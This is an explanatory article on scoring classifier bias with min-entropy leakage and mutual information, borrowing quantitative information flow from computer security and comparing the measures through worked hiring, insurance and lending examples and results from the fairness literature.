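# Min-entropy leakage and mutual information as severity scores for bias in classifiers

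## Treating a biased decision as a leak of the protected attribute

Min-entropy leakage and mutual information measure how much one thing reveals about another. Both can serve as severity scores for bias in a classifier, a program that uses facts about a person to make a decision such as "accept" or "reject". When the decision depends on a characteristic it should not, such as sex, race or age, anyone who sees the decision learns a little about that characteristic. The stronger the dependence, the more they learn, and both measures express this amount in bits.

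Most information-theoretic work on fairness uses mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. Min-entropy leakage comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour helps an outsider work out a secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes the basic set-up. A system takes in a secret and produces an observable output, which an attacker uses to revise their beliefs about the secret. The leak is how much the output changes the attacker's prospects. Some leaks are intended, as when a census office publishes statistics about a population, while others are faults, as when the final tally of an electronic vote reveals somebody's ballot. The paper notes that researchers have already applied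 the framework to fairness, among other fields.

### From secret inputs to protected attributes

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk state the basic requirement of secure information flow for a program p with two inputs, a secret h and a public value l. The program is secure if p(h, l) = p(h′, l) for all secrets h and h′ and every l, which means that changing the secret never changes the output. Security researchers call this property noninterference.

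Beckert and colleagues then replace the secret with a protected attribute, a characteristic that a decision should not depend on, written G from here on. The same equation now means that a person's group makes no difference to the decision if everything else about the person stays fixed. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) notes that a standard fairness condition, statistical independence between a published output and a private attribute, is called "perfect privacy" or "perfect secrecy" in the privacy literature.

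One practical benefit of the correspondence is that fairness researchers can use tools that security researchers have spent decades building. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) analyzed the Java program that the German government publishes for computing wage tax. The program needs the employee's religious affiliation because it also computes church tax, and a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax. Nobody could test every combination of inputs, since there are 35 and 21 of them can be any integer. Using an off-the-shelf information-flow tool, Teuber and Beckert showed automatically that religion has no influence on the wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023.

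The analogy is imperfect because a loan applicant's sex, unlike a password, usually doesn't need to be hidden, and the applicant may have stated it on the form. The observer, whom security researchers call the adversary, is therefore imaginary in fairness work. The observer tries to infer the attribute from the decision, and the observer's success measures how strongly the decision depends on the attribute.

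Both fields also have to allow justified exceptions. Even a good password checker leaks something, since "incorrect password" rules out one possibility, and security researchers use the term declassification for leaks they decide to permit. In the credit program that Beckert and colleagues use as their fairness example, age is a protected attribute, but a lender may have good reason to ask whether the borrower will retire before the loan term ends. The specification could therefore let the program check that condition and nothing else about age. Guarantees are harder to establish when such exceptions are allowed. A corrigendum withdraws Teuber and Beckert's claim that if a program treats people alike within permitted categories, acceptance rates within each category must be equal across groups. Marco Favier found a counterexample, a program that treats people alike in this way but, within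 one category, accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other. The results on plain noninterference and on quantitative measures are unaffected.

Noninterference has two further limits for classifiers. The tools that prove it analyze source code, and Beckert and colleagues acknowledge that these tools mostly cannot handle programs built by machine learning. It is also a yes-or-no property, so a classifier that gives one group a 1% disadvantage fails it, as does one that rejects the whole group. Security researchers addressed the same problem in password checkers with quantitative information flow, which measures the leak and treats noninterference as the special case where the measure is zero.

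### What counts as a fairness defect

A fairness defect is any case, input or model in which the decision depends on the protected attribute. Researchers define "depends" in several ways, and the differences will matter later.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The parity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of those rates, so a classifier that accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another has a gap of ten percentage points. Demographic parity doesn't account for differences between groups in the outcome being predicted. Equalized odds accounts for them by requiring the rates to match among people with the same true outcome, as defined in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022). For a loan classifier, this means that approval rates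 must be equal across groups among those who would repay, and also among those who would default.

Other definitions apply to one person at a time. Individual discrimination occurs when changing only a person's protected attribute changes the decision. For a deterministic program, this is a failure of noninterference. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group from the start, with everything that group membership causes changing as well. Checking this therefore requires a causal model, which specifies which characteristics influence which.

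Teuber and Beckert adapt a car insurance example that shows why the causal model matters. In their hypothetical world, aggressive drivers cause accidents, and both aggressiveness and gender affect how powerful a car people drive. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. One classifier sets premiums from engine power alone, without using gender. About 36% of drivers would get a different decision from it if their gender had been different, because gender affects engine power. A second classifier also uses gender to correct for this effect, and is counterfactually fair. The test of individual discrimination gives the opposite result, since the first classifier passes it and the second fails.

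Lawyers draw a related distinction between disparate treatment, where the decision process itself uses the protected attribute, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups whatever the process. The insurer's gender-blind classifier has disparate impact without disparate treatment. Teuber and Beckert give an example of the opposite, a program that decides on requests for loans of between 1 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely. It grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other. The program approves each gender half the time, so the parity gap is zero, but changing only an applicant's gender would almost always change the decision.

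A common test for disparate impact uses the ratio of acceptance rates rather than their difference, which is the parity gap. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) applies the four-fifths rule from American employment discrimination law, which sets the threshold for adverse impact at a ratio of 0.8 between the lowest and highest acceptance rates. Rates of 40% and 50% are exactly at this threshold.

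### Channel, prior and joint distribution

Measuring a leak requires three probability tables. D denotes the decision the observer sees, which may be a label such as "accept" or a numerical score.

The channel gives the probability of each decision for each value of the protected attribute, written P(d|g). It has one row per group, and each row sums to one. The prior, P(g), is the distribution of the protected attribute that the observer assumes before seeing the decision. An observer with no other information might use each group's share of the applicants. Multiplying the prior by the channel gives the joint distribution, P(g)P(d|g), the probability that a randomly chosen applicant belongs to group g and receives decision d. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, state the usual assumption that the observer knows the channel. The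 observer then knows how often the classifier accepts members of each group and is uncertain only about which group a given applicant belongs to.

When a decision-making program also uses features such as income and education, each entry in the channel is an average over the other features of a group's members. A channel of group acceptance rates can therefore show disparate impact, but it cannot distinguish a classifier that uses race directly from one that uses postcodes correlated with race. It also cannot detect that the loan program treats the genders differently, because the program approves them equally often, which makes the channel's two rows identical.

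Nogueira (2023), in *On the relation of privacy and fairness*, gives a simple channel that will serve as the running example. A classifier screens job applicants and accepts 50% of one racial group and 40% of the other. Call them group A and group B, and suppose for now that the groups are equally large. Out of 1,000 applicants, the outcomes are on average these:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
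|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Group B | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Both groups | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Dividing each of the four inner entries by 1,000 gives the joint distribution: 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30.

### Counting the leak by guesses

Vulnerability is the observer's chance of guessing the attribute correctly in one try. Before seeing any decision, the best an observer can do is name the most common group, so

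V(G) = max over g of P(g).

In the example this is 0.50. Now let the observer see the decision. Among the 450 accepted applicants 250 belong to group A, so the best guess for an accepted person is A, and it is right 250 times. Among the 550 rejected applicants 300 belong to group B, so the best guess there is B, and it is right 300 times. That makes 550 correct guesses in 1,000, or 0.55. The general formula for this posterior vulnerability follows the same steps, taking the largest entry in each column of the joint distribution and adding them up:

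V(G|D) = sum over d of max over g of P(g)P(d|g).

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

min-entropy leakage = log2( V(G|D) / V(G) ).

Here the ratio is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.138 bits. A leakage of one bit would mean that the decision doubles the observer's chance of success, and zero means that it does not help this observer. An observer may have aims other than guessing correctly in one try, and a table called a gain function can describe them.

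Aalmoes and colleagues consider an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no decision and has to name one of two groups. The attacker has four possible guessing rules: always name A, always name B, name A for accepted people and B for rejected ones, or the reverse. The researchers prove that the best of the four achieves a balanced accuracy of exactly (1 + parity gap)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates within each group, so it equals one-guess success when the groups are the same size. This is why a parity gap of 0.10 gives a one-guess success of 0.55. In this setting, one-guess success can be calculated from the parity gap, which many fairness researchers already report, and vice versa.

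Aalmoes and colleagues trained neural networks to predict income from American census data, with race and sex removed from the training data. Their attack still inferred sex from the yes-or-no predictions with a balanced accuracy of 0.58, and race with 0.56. By the same theorem, those figures correspond to parity gaps of about 16 and 12 percentage points, somewhat more than in the hiring example.

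### Counting the leak by uncertainty

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the observer is over the whole distribution, where vulnerability looks only at its largest entry:

H(G) = − sum over g of P(g) log2 P(g).

Alvim and colleagues interpret the entropy H(G) as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this person in one of these three groups?", that an observer using the best strategy needs to determine the attribute with certainty. With two equally likely groups, the observer needs one question, and H(G) is one bit. If 90% of applicants belonged to one group, H(G) would be only 0.47 bits. The observer would still need one question for any single applicant, so the average of 0.47 makes literal sense only if the observer can pool questions about many applicants.

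Mutual information is the average drop in this entropy once the decision is known:

I(G;D) = H(G) − H(G|D),

where H(G|D) is the entropy that remains after each decision, weighted by how often that decision occurs. Lecture slides from a security course, Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), reduce the idea to a slogan, in which the initial uncertainty equals the information leaked plus the remaining uncertainty.

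In the hiring example, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group. An accepted applicant belongs to group A with probability 250/450, or 0.556, and the entropy of that split is 0.9911 bits. A rejected applicant belongs to group A with probability 250/550, or 0.455, and the entropy is 0.9940 bits. Weighting these entropies by the acceptance and rejection rates, 0.45 and 0.55, gives 0.9927 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.9927 = 0.0073 bits.

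The definition uses an average over outputs, and a single output can increase entropy. In an example that Soares and colleagues take from earlier work, a secret has three possible values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. When an output rules out the most likely value, the observer has learned something, yet the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit because two equally likely candidates remain. Entropy averaged over all outputs can never rise, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero exactly when decision and attribute are independent, that is, when every group has the same row in the channel.

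This last property explains much of mutual information's appeal in fairness research. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) use the mutual information between attribute and prediction to measure statistical parity. For equalized odds, they compute it separately for each true outcome and take a weighted sum. The formula stays the same when there are many groups, or when the groups are combinations such as race and sex together, whereas rates have to be compared pair by pair. They also add the measure to the quantity that a model minimizes during training, which penalizes the model for depending on the attribute.

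Other methods pursue the same goal without retraining. *CAFP* (2026) runs a trained model twice for each person, once for each group the person might belong to, and averages the two predictions. If the person's other features are statistically independent of the attribute, the averaged prediction has zero mutual information with it. The paper also describes the method as reducing mutual information by construction when the features and attribute are related, which seems too strong. In the car insurance example, the classifier that uses gender already reveals nothing about gender. Averaging its predictions over gender would remove the correction, and the predictions would then reveal gender through engine power.

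Mutual information is also symmetric, unlike one-guess success. The decision gives as many bits about the group as the group gives about the decision. Nogueira treats these as two flows, and associates privacy with the flow from decision to group and fairness with the flow from group to decision. The direction matters for one-guess success. Suppose an observer of the hiring example wants to guess the decision. Without knowing the applicant's group, the observer guesses "rejected" and is right 55% of the time. If the applicant is known to be from group A, either guess is right 50% of the time, and for group B "rejected" is right 60% of the time. With equal groups the average is again 55%, so knowing the group has not helped, although the classifier is plainly biased. Min-entropy leakage as defined above runs from decision to attribute, and it does detect the bias in that direction. Someone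 who follows Nogueira in treating fairness as the opposite flow could reasonably object that this is the wrong direction to measure, but the objection does not apply to mutual information because its value is the same in both directions.

### Why 0.138 and 0.0073 are not rival estimates

The same ten-point gap gives a min-entropy leakage of 0.138 bits and a mutual information of 0.0073 bits, but this does not mean that min-entropy leakage detects nineteen times as much bias. The two scores look comparable because both are in bits and, for two equal groups, both range from zero, when the decision is independent of the group, to one, when the decision completely reveals the group.

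One bit of min-entropy leakage means that the chance of guessing the protected attribute correctly in one try doubles. One bit of mutual information means that identifying the attribute takes one fewer yes-or-no question on average. There is no fixed conversion between the two. Suppose the employer narrows the gap by accepting 45% of group B instead of 40%. Min-entropy leakage falls to 0.070 bits, about half of what it was, while mutual information falls to 0.0018 bits, about a quarter, so the ratio between them rises from roughly 19 to roughly 39. For small gaps between groups of equal size, min-entropy leakage grows in proportion to the gap and mutual information in proportion to its square.

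A small value of mutual information is therefore not evidence that a defect is trivial. A threshold that makes sense for one measure, say 0.1 bits, would flag the hiring classifier on min-entropy leakage but pass it on mutual information. Monnier and colleagues also warn that raw mutual information values for different fairness notions, such as parity and equalized odds, do not in general share a scale, and they suggest dividing by the entropy of the outcome to compare across notions.

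Only the order of the two measures' scores can be compared, and both rate the five-point gap as less severe than the ten-point gap. A developer with limited time may need only that order. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) built the testing tool DICE, presented in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, with the stated aim of helping developers rank defects by severity. A newer tool, the code-editor extension of Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, trains a neural network on a dataset, varies each person's protected attributes and reports two scores in bits, one from Shannon entropy and one from min-entropy. Both scores put three standard datasets in the same order, with averages of 0.935 and 0.428 bits respectively for German Credit, 0.619 and 0.214 for Adult Census Income, and 0.284 and 0.108 for Bank Marketing.

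A third measure in the same tool ranks German Credit as the least biased of the three datasets, although it has the worst scores in bits. This measure is the ratio of the lowest to the highest probability of a favourable prediction as the protected attributes vary. It averaged 0.94 for German Credit, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari interpret the conflict as a disagreement between individual and group views of fairness, but at least part of it may have a simpler explanation. Their Shannon score is the entropy of the prediction averaged over a person's variants. A model that gave everyone a 65% chance of a favourable prediction, whatever their protected attributes, would score 0.93 bits, even though its mutual information in the sense defined above would be zero. The score therefore mixes the influence of the attribute with the model's ordinary uncertainty.

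Agreement on three dataset averages is also weak evidence that min-entropy leakage and mutual information rank individual defects in the same order, and developers fix individual defects. If a developer must fix the worst defect first, does the choice of measure change which defect that is?

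## What each measure guarantees

In computer security, the choice of measure can change which of two leaks ranks as more severe, as Geoffrey Smith showed in 2009 with two short programs. Most researchers who measured leaks at that time used mutual information. Smith objected that the number of bits leaked should indicate how much danger a secret is in. Mutual information does not reliably indicate this when the danger is that someone will guess the secret on the first try.

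### Smith's two programs

Both programs take a secret of 8k bits, where k is at least 2. Every value of the secret is equally likely. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The last-bits program prints the last k + 1 bits of the secret.

The secret determines each program's output, so the mutual information between secret and output is the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log2(8/7) = 0.169 bits. The remaining probability of 1/8 is spread over the multiples of 8. Each has probability 2^(−8k), and together they contribute 1/8 × 8k = k bits, so the total is k + 0.169 bits. The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs, so its mutual information is k + 1 bits, slightly more than that of the all-or-nothing program.

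One-guess success gives a very different picture. The all-or-nothing program hands over the secret one time in eight, so the observer succeeds with a probability of about 1/8. The last-bits program always leaves 7k − 1 bits unknown, and the observer succeeds with probability 2^(−(7k−1)). For a 16-bit secret, where k = 2, the figures are:

| | All-or-nothing program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
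| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| One-guess success | 0.125 | 0.00012 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

Mutual information ranks the last-bits program as the worse leak, although the other program makes a correct guess about a thousand times more likely.

The all-or-nothing program leaves about 7k bits of entropy on average, but in one case out of eight it leaves none. In their lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow*, Gaboardi and Stoughton warn that an observer facing H bits of entropy may guess correctly with a probability greater than 2^(−H). Their example is a secret with ten possible values and an entropy of about 2.44 bits, for which 2^(−H) is about 0.18 but the likeliest value has probability 0.5. The chance of success is always at least 2^(−H), a known result that Sason and Verdú (2017) include in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary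 Hypothesis Testing*. Low remaining entropy therefore guarantees that a secret is easy to guess, but a secret with high remaining entropy may be easy to guess too.

Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate in terms of entropy, but Smith showed that this bound is often very weak. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, it guarantees an error rate of at least 81%, while the true rate is above 99.9999%. Nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because it is nearly exact for the all-or-nothing program.

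Smith proposed measuring vulnerability directly, which leads to min-entropy leakage, but acknowledged that this measure can give nearly the same score to different threats. A third program always prints everything except the last three bits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is about 8k − 3 bits, almost the same as that of the all-or-nothing program, but its observer never learns the whole secret and can always narrow it down to eight values. Smith noted that this is worse if the observer may guess several times. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because its observer knows when a guess is safe. Mutual information clearly separates the two programs. For a 16-bit secret, it is 2.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 13 bits for the third program. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) makes a related criticism of min-entropy leakage,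 describing it as "essentially disregarding" what the observer learns about less likely values.

### The reply from defenders of Shannon entropy

Smith's comparison assumes that all secrets are equally likely. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, replied that this assumption is not part of either program and that a different one reverses the result. If the secret is never divisible by 8, the all-or-nothing program always prints 1 and reveals nothing, while the last-bits program still helps the observer. Malacaria concedes that such a prior may look pathological but argues that, even if it is, a judgment about code should not depend on it.

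Malacaria also showed when the choice of prior doesn't matter. A deterministic program divides its possible secrets into blocks, one for each output. If one program's blocks subdivide another's, someone observing the first program's output can distinguish any secrets that someone observing the second's can. Malacaria brings together proofs that this condition is equivalent to the first program leaking at least as much under every prior, and that the equivalence holds for mutual information, for min-entropy leakage, and for the reduction in the expected number of guesses. The measures can disagree only when neither program's blocks subdivide the other's, as is the case for Smith's two programs.

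This is a good argument against treating Smith's ranking as a fact about the code, but it doesn't favour mutual information, whose ranking also reverses under a different prior. If every secret is divisible by 8, the all-or-nothing program reveals all 8k − 3 unknown bits and the last-bits program reveals only k − 2. The objection is also weaker in fairness work, where an employer can count the applicants in each group and use the actual shares as the prior. The theorem doesn't help much there. With two groups, a deterministic table from group to decision reveals either everything or nothing, so every measure agrees. Disagreements arise from tables with intermediate probabilities, such as acceptance rates of 50% and 40%.

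Malacaria's other defence is a uniqueness theorem by Nakamura. A measure must be Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor, if it depends continuously on the probabilities of the blocks, ignores how they are labelled, adds up over independent observations and satisfies a rule against double counting. This is a strong reason to use Shannon entropy for adding up leaks, but it is not evidence that a larger total means more harm.

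*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) traces the disagreement to what Shannon's theory was designed for. The Shannon capacity of a channel concerns how many messages a receiver can reconstruct with almost no errors, but an eavesdropper who guesses correctly only one time in eight has still achieved a serious breach.

Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, refer to a "long standing debate" over Shannon entropy and min-entropy, and cover both in a single framework. They accept any continuous measure of uncertainty that is concave, meaning that if a coin toss decides which of two distributions produces the secret, the uncertainty is at least the average of the two distributions' uncertainties. Shannon entropy and the chance of a wrong guess are both concave. Min-entropy is not, but it is a simple function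 of that chance. They also show that every such measure is the expected loss of an observer with some decision to make. The right measure therefore depends on the observer, since the error rate matters to one who has a single guess, while mutual information suits one who places bets.

Security researchers have largely adopted min-entropy, the guessing-based measure, which is the consensus definition according to 2025 slides from Aarhus University. Fairness researchers have mostly kept mutual information.

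### Full dependence for a few, or slight dependence for everyone

Smith's programs correspond to two patterns of bias. A classifier may depend completely on the protected attribute for a few people and not at all for the rest, like the all-or-nothing program. Or it may depend on the attribute slightly for everyone, like the last-bits program.

Smith's result applies to classifiers when the attribute has many values. Suppose an insurer's customers fall into 64 equally common combinations of race, sex and age band. One pricing model gives seven in eight customers a standard premium, regardless of group, and gives the rest a premium unique to their combination. Its mutual information is 1/8 × 6 = 0.75 bits. Another model charges half of the combinations a high premium and the other half a low one, which reveals 1 bit about every customer. The second model is therefore worse by mutual information.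 The first is worse by min-entropy leakage, because the chance of guessing a customer's combination from the premium in one try is 13.9% under the first model and 3.1% under the second.

With two equally large groups, the disagreement goes the other way. Compare the employer in the running example, who accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, with a highly selective employer who accepts 5% of group A and nobody from group B:

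| | Accepts 50% of A, 40% of B | Accepts 5% of A, 0% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| One-guess success | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.138 bits | 0.070 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.0073 bits | 0.0255 bits |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 0.8 | 0 |

In this case, mutual information gives full dependence for a few people the higher severity score, because the two measures weight certainty differently. With two equal groups, a decision that makes the observer 55% sure of someone's group adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a correct guess, and one that makes the observer certain adds 50, or ten times as much. The first decision reduces entropy by 0.0072 bits and the second by 1 bit, about 138 times as much. With 64 groups, certainty reduces entropy 6 times as much as a one-bit hint does, but it increases the chance of a correct guess by 63 times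 as much.

A developer who must fix the worst defect first would therefore choose differently depending on the measure, even with a yes-or-no decision and equal groups. Either choice is defensible. If group B has 500 applicants, raising its acceptance rate to group A's would help 50 of them at the first employer and 25 at the selective one, but the selective employer accepts no one from group B. The four-fifths rule uses a ratio, so it agrees with mutual information here that the selective employer is worse.

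### How far each measure limits the other

For a two-valued attribute, the error rate of the best guess confines the remaining entropy to a definite range. Let e be the observer's chance of guessing wrong after seeing the decision, so e = 1 − V(G|D). Let h(p) be the entropy of a variable that takes its two values with probabilities p and 1 − p:

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

For a decision d, let e_d be the chance that the best guess is wrong. With two groups, e_d is at most 1/2, and the entropy left after that decision is h(e_d).

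The graph of h is an arch that starts at 0 when p = 0 and reaches 1 when p = 1/2. Between those points it never falls below the straight line joining them, which has height 2p. So h(e_d) ≥ 2e_d for every decision. Averaging both sides over all decisions, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

2e ≤ H(G|D).

The upper limit uses the same arch shape. For any such curve, the average of the heights at several points is no greater than the height at the average point, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. The average of h(e_d) is H(G|D), and the average of e_d is e. Therefore

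H(G|D) ≤ h(e).

The upper limit is the two-valued case of Fano's inequality. Credit for the lower limit is unclear. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) names Kovalevskij as possibly the first to find it, in 1965, while Sason and Verdú credit Baladová, Chu and Chueh, and Hellman and Raviv.

If the two groups are also equally large, the observer starts with one bit of entropy, so the limits on mutual information are

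1 − h(e) ≤ I(G;D) ≤ 1 − 2e.

For a given min-entropy leakage, mutual information is lowest when every decision leaves the observer equally unsure of the person's group, meaning that there is slight dependence for everyone. It is highest when some decisions reveal the group and the rest reveal nothing about it, meaning that there is full dependence for a few people.

A one-guess success of 0.55 means that e = 0.45, and mutual information can then be anywhere from 0.0072 to 0.10 bits. For a yes-or-no decision, the exact limit derived by Hu and Xing gives a lower maximum of 0.052 bits. An employer who accepts 10% of group A and nobody from group B reaches this maximum, while one who accepts 55% of group A and 45% of group B is at the minimum of 0.0072 bits. The parity gap and min-entropy leakage are the same in both cases, but mutual information differs by a factor of about seven.

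Because this range is so wide, a much smaller gap can have higher mutual information than a larger one. An employer who accepts 1.5% of group A and nobody from group B scores 0.0075 bits, slightly more than the 0.0073 bits of the employer with the ten-point gap. For yes-or-no decisions, a ten-point gap is guaranteed to score higher than a smaller one only if the smaller gap is below about 1.4 points.

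If mutual information is 0.0073 bits, one-guess success is between 50.4% and 55.0%. The upper bound is useful because a small mutual information rules out a large parity gap.

The limits become much less informative with more groups. The inequality 2e ≤ H(G|D) still holds, but *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* calls it "extremely loose" once the remaining entropy exceeds one bit. At two bits or more, it allows any error rate up to 100%.

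For any number of equally common groups, min-entropy leakage is never smaller than mutual information. Both measures start from the same entropy, and Sason and Verdú prove that the remaining min-entropy cannot exceed the remaining Shannon entropy. Monjezi and colleagues state the same inequality for the two scores in DICE. An auditor who caps min-entropy leakage at 0.1 bits therefore caps mutual information at 0.1 bits too. The inequality can fail when group sizes differ, because min-entropy leakage can then be zero despite unequal treatment.

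### What mutual information guarantees

Mutual information is zero only when the decision and the attribute are independent, so a score of zero guarantees demographic parity across groups of any nonzero size.

Low mutual information (I) also limits the covariance that an auditor can find between decisions and groups after assigning numbers to each. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) shows that this covariance, divided by the product of the largest absolute value in each set of numbers, is at most √(2I). The limit is tightest when I is measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). In the hiring example, the auditor could code "accepted" and group A as +1, and "rejected" and group B as −1. The covariance is then 0.10, the same as the parity gap and just below the limit of 0.1006. For the selective employer, the limit is 0.19 but the covariance is only 0.05. A low score therefore limits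 what every test of this kind can find, but a high score doesn't mean that a given test will find much.

Mutual information also obeys a chain rule. If the observer sees two decisions, such as a shortlisting and then a job offer,

I(G; D1, D2) = I(G; D1) + I(G; D2 | D1).

The last term is the information that the second decision adds for someone who already knows the first. No term can be negative, so an auditor can divide a total leak among the stages of a process. Min-entropy doesn't add up in this way. Sason and Verdú point out that for Rényi entropies, the family containing both Shannon entropy and min-entropy, the entropy of two variables together can exceed the sum of their separate entropies, though this never happens with Shannon entropy.

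The chain rule also applies to combinations of attributes. Suppose equal numbers of white women, white men, black women and black men apply to an employer who accepts all the white women and black men and rejects everyone else. The decision has zero mutual information with race and zero with sex, but one bit with the two together. By the chain rule, that bit is the information the decision gives about sex to someone who already knows the applicant's race.

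Conditioning on the true outcome Y in the same way gives the weighted sum already described for equalized odds, with each outcome weighted by how common it is:

I(G; D | Y) = sum over y of P(y) × (mutual information between G and D among people with outcome y).

This is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

### How fairness researchers use it

Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues brought mutual information into classifier training in 2012, with *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Their prejudice index is the mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute. The method penalizes this index during training, as does its direct successor, the framework by Monnier and colleagues. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and independence.

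Kamishima's normalized version, as given in Holistic AI's toolkit documentation (*Prejudice Remover Regularizer*), divides the index by √(H(D)H(G)). Normalizing makes a difference when a decision is rare, because the decisions then have little entropy. It leaves the hiring classifier's score at 0.0073 but raises the selective employer's from 0.0255 to 0.062, which increases the disagreement with the parity gap.

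Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, applied conditional mutual information to equalized odds. Their method compresses a person's features into a new variable U and makes predictions from U alone. It chooses U to carry as much information as possible about the true outcome Y, while keeping I(G; U | Y) at or below a threshold C and the information U retains about the original features at or below a second threshold. Setting C to zero would require exact equalized odds. Their algorithm did not always converge, which they took as a sign that some levels of fairness may be unattainable at a given accuracy. That inference is weak, since an algorithm can fail to find a solution that exists.

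*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) studies the case where the designer sees only data correlated with the sensitive attribute and the task variable. The paper allows a small dependence on the attribute, which makes mutual information approximately quadratic. With this approximation, the design becomes a standard optimization problem whose solution has exact formulas under some conditions.

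Xu measures a prediction's usefulness by the information it gives about the true outcome, and its violation of equalized odds by I(G; D | Y). By the chain rule, the two add up to the information that the prediction gives about outcome and group together. Usefulness and fairness need not conflict in general, but Xu proves that they can when a person's other features are independent of the group given the true outcome and every combination of group and outcome is possible. Under these conditions, a predictor with zero violation is no more useful than the best predictor that ignores the group. In Xu's experiments on the Adult census data, models were more useful than predictors without group information only when they violated equalized odds to some degree.

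Mutual information is hard to calculate for complex data such as images, so researchers who minimize it must choose an approximation. Many popular methods estimate a lower bound, but minimizing a lower bound can leave the true value high. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a glaucoma detection model that combines images and text, therefore recommends using an upper bound for fairness training.

In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) score the bias in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. They began with mutual information as the score, but they wanted to publish it under differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide the influence of any one person's record. Mutual information is too sensitive to individual records for this, so they replaced it with a measure based on total variation distance.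 That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual joint probabilities and those that independence would produce.

In the hiring example, the joint probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30. If group and decision were independent, they would be 0.225, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.275. The distance between the two distributions is 0.05, which equals the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 in the probability of guessing the group correctly in one try. The two quantities are always equal when there are two groups of the same size. Vologdin and colleagues present the distance as a stand-in for mutual information, but for two such groups it ranks classifiers in the same order as min-entropy leakage. On a sample of the Adult data, their scores followed the same pattern as the parity gaps of two trained models across four fairness criteria.

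### Features that a business may lawfully use

American employment law lets employers use some criteria that produce unequal outcomes if the criteria are necessary for the job. A fire service may test whether applicants can carry someone out of a burning building, even if men pass more often than women. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) try to separate the disparity that such critical features explain from the disparity that remains.

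Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it can miss bias in them. If biased hiring decisions serve as the true outcomes, a classifier that perfectly reproduces those decisions satisfies equalized odds. Demographic parity can reduce a classifier's use of a feature that is critical to the decision. In one of Dutta and colleagues' case studies, training for parity greatly reduced the weight of the critical feature because that feature was correlated with the protected attribute.

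An alternative measure, I(G; D | C), conditions on the critical features C, but it can flag a fair decision. Suppose the critical feature is a test score that includes an undeserved extra point for everyone in group A, and the employer subtracts the point and hires on ability alone. The decision is independent of the group. Among people with the same test score, however, members of group B have more ability and receive more offers, so the conditional mutual information is positive. Dutta and colleagues therefore split it into unique information about the group, which the decision contains and the critical features do not, and synergistic information, which appears only when the observer combines the decision with the critical features. In the test example, all of the conditional mutual information is synergistic.

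Unique information avoids this false alarm but misses some real discrimination. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a software company shows a job advertisement only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each sex has strong skills, both sexes see the advertisement equally often. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage are then both zero, although the company hides the advertisement from every woman with strong skills. If coding skill is not a critical feature, unique information is zero too. Conditioning on coding skill would expose the bias, because among people with the same skill level, the decision completely reveals a person's sex.

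Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated only from the observed joint probabilities can satisfy all six properties they want. For example, the measure must be zero whenever the attribute has no causal influence on the decision, and it must detect hidden discrimination like that in the advertisement. Their own measure satisfies all six but requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other features.

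## Scoring individual cases in neural networks by bits of protected information

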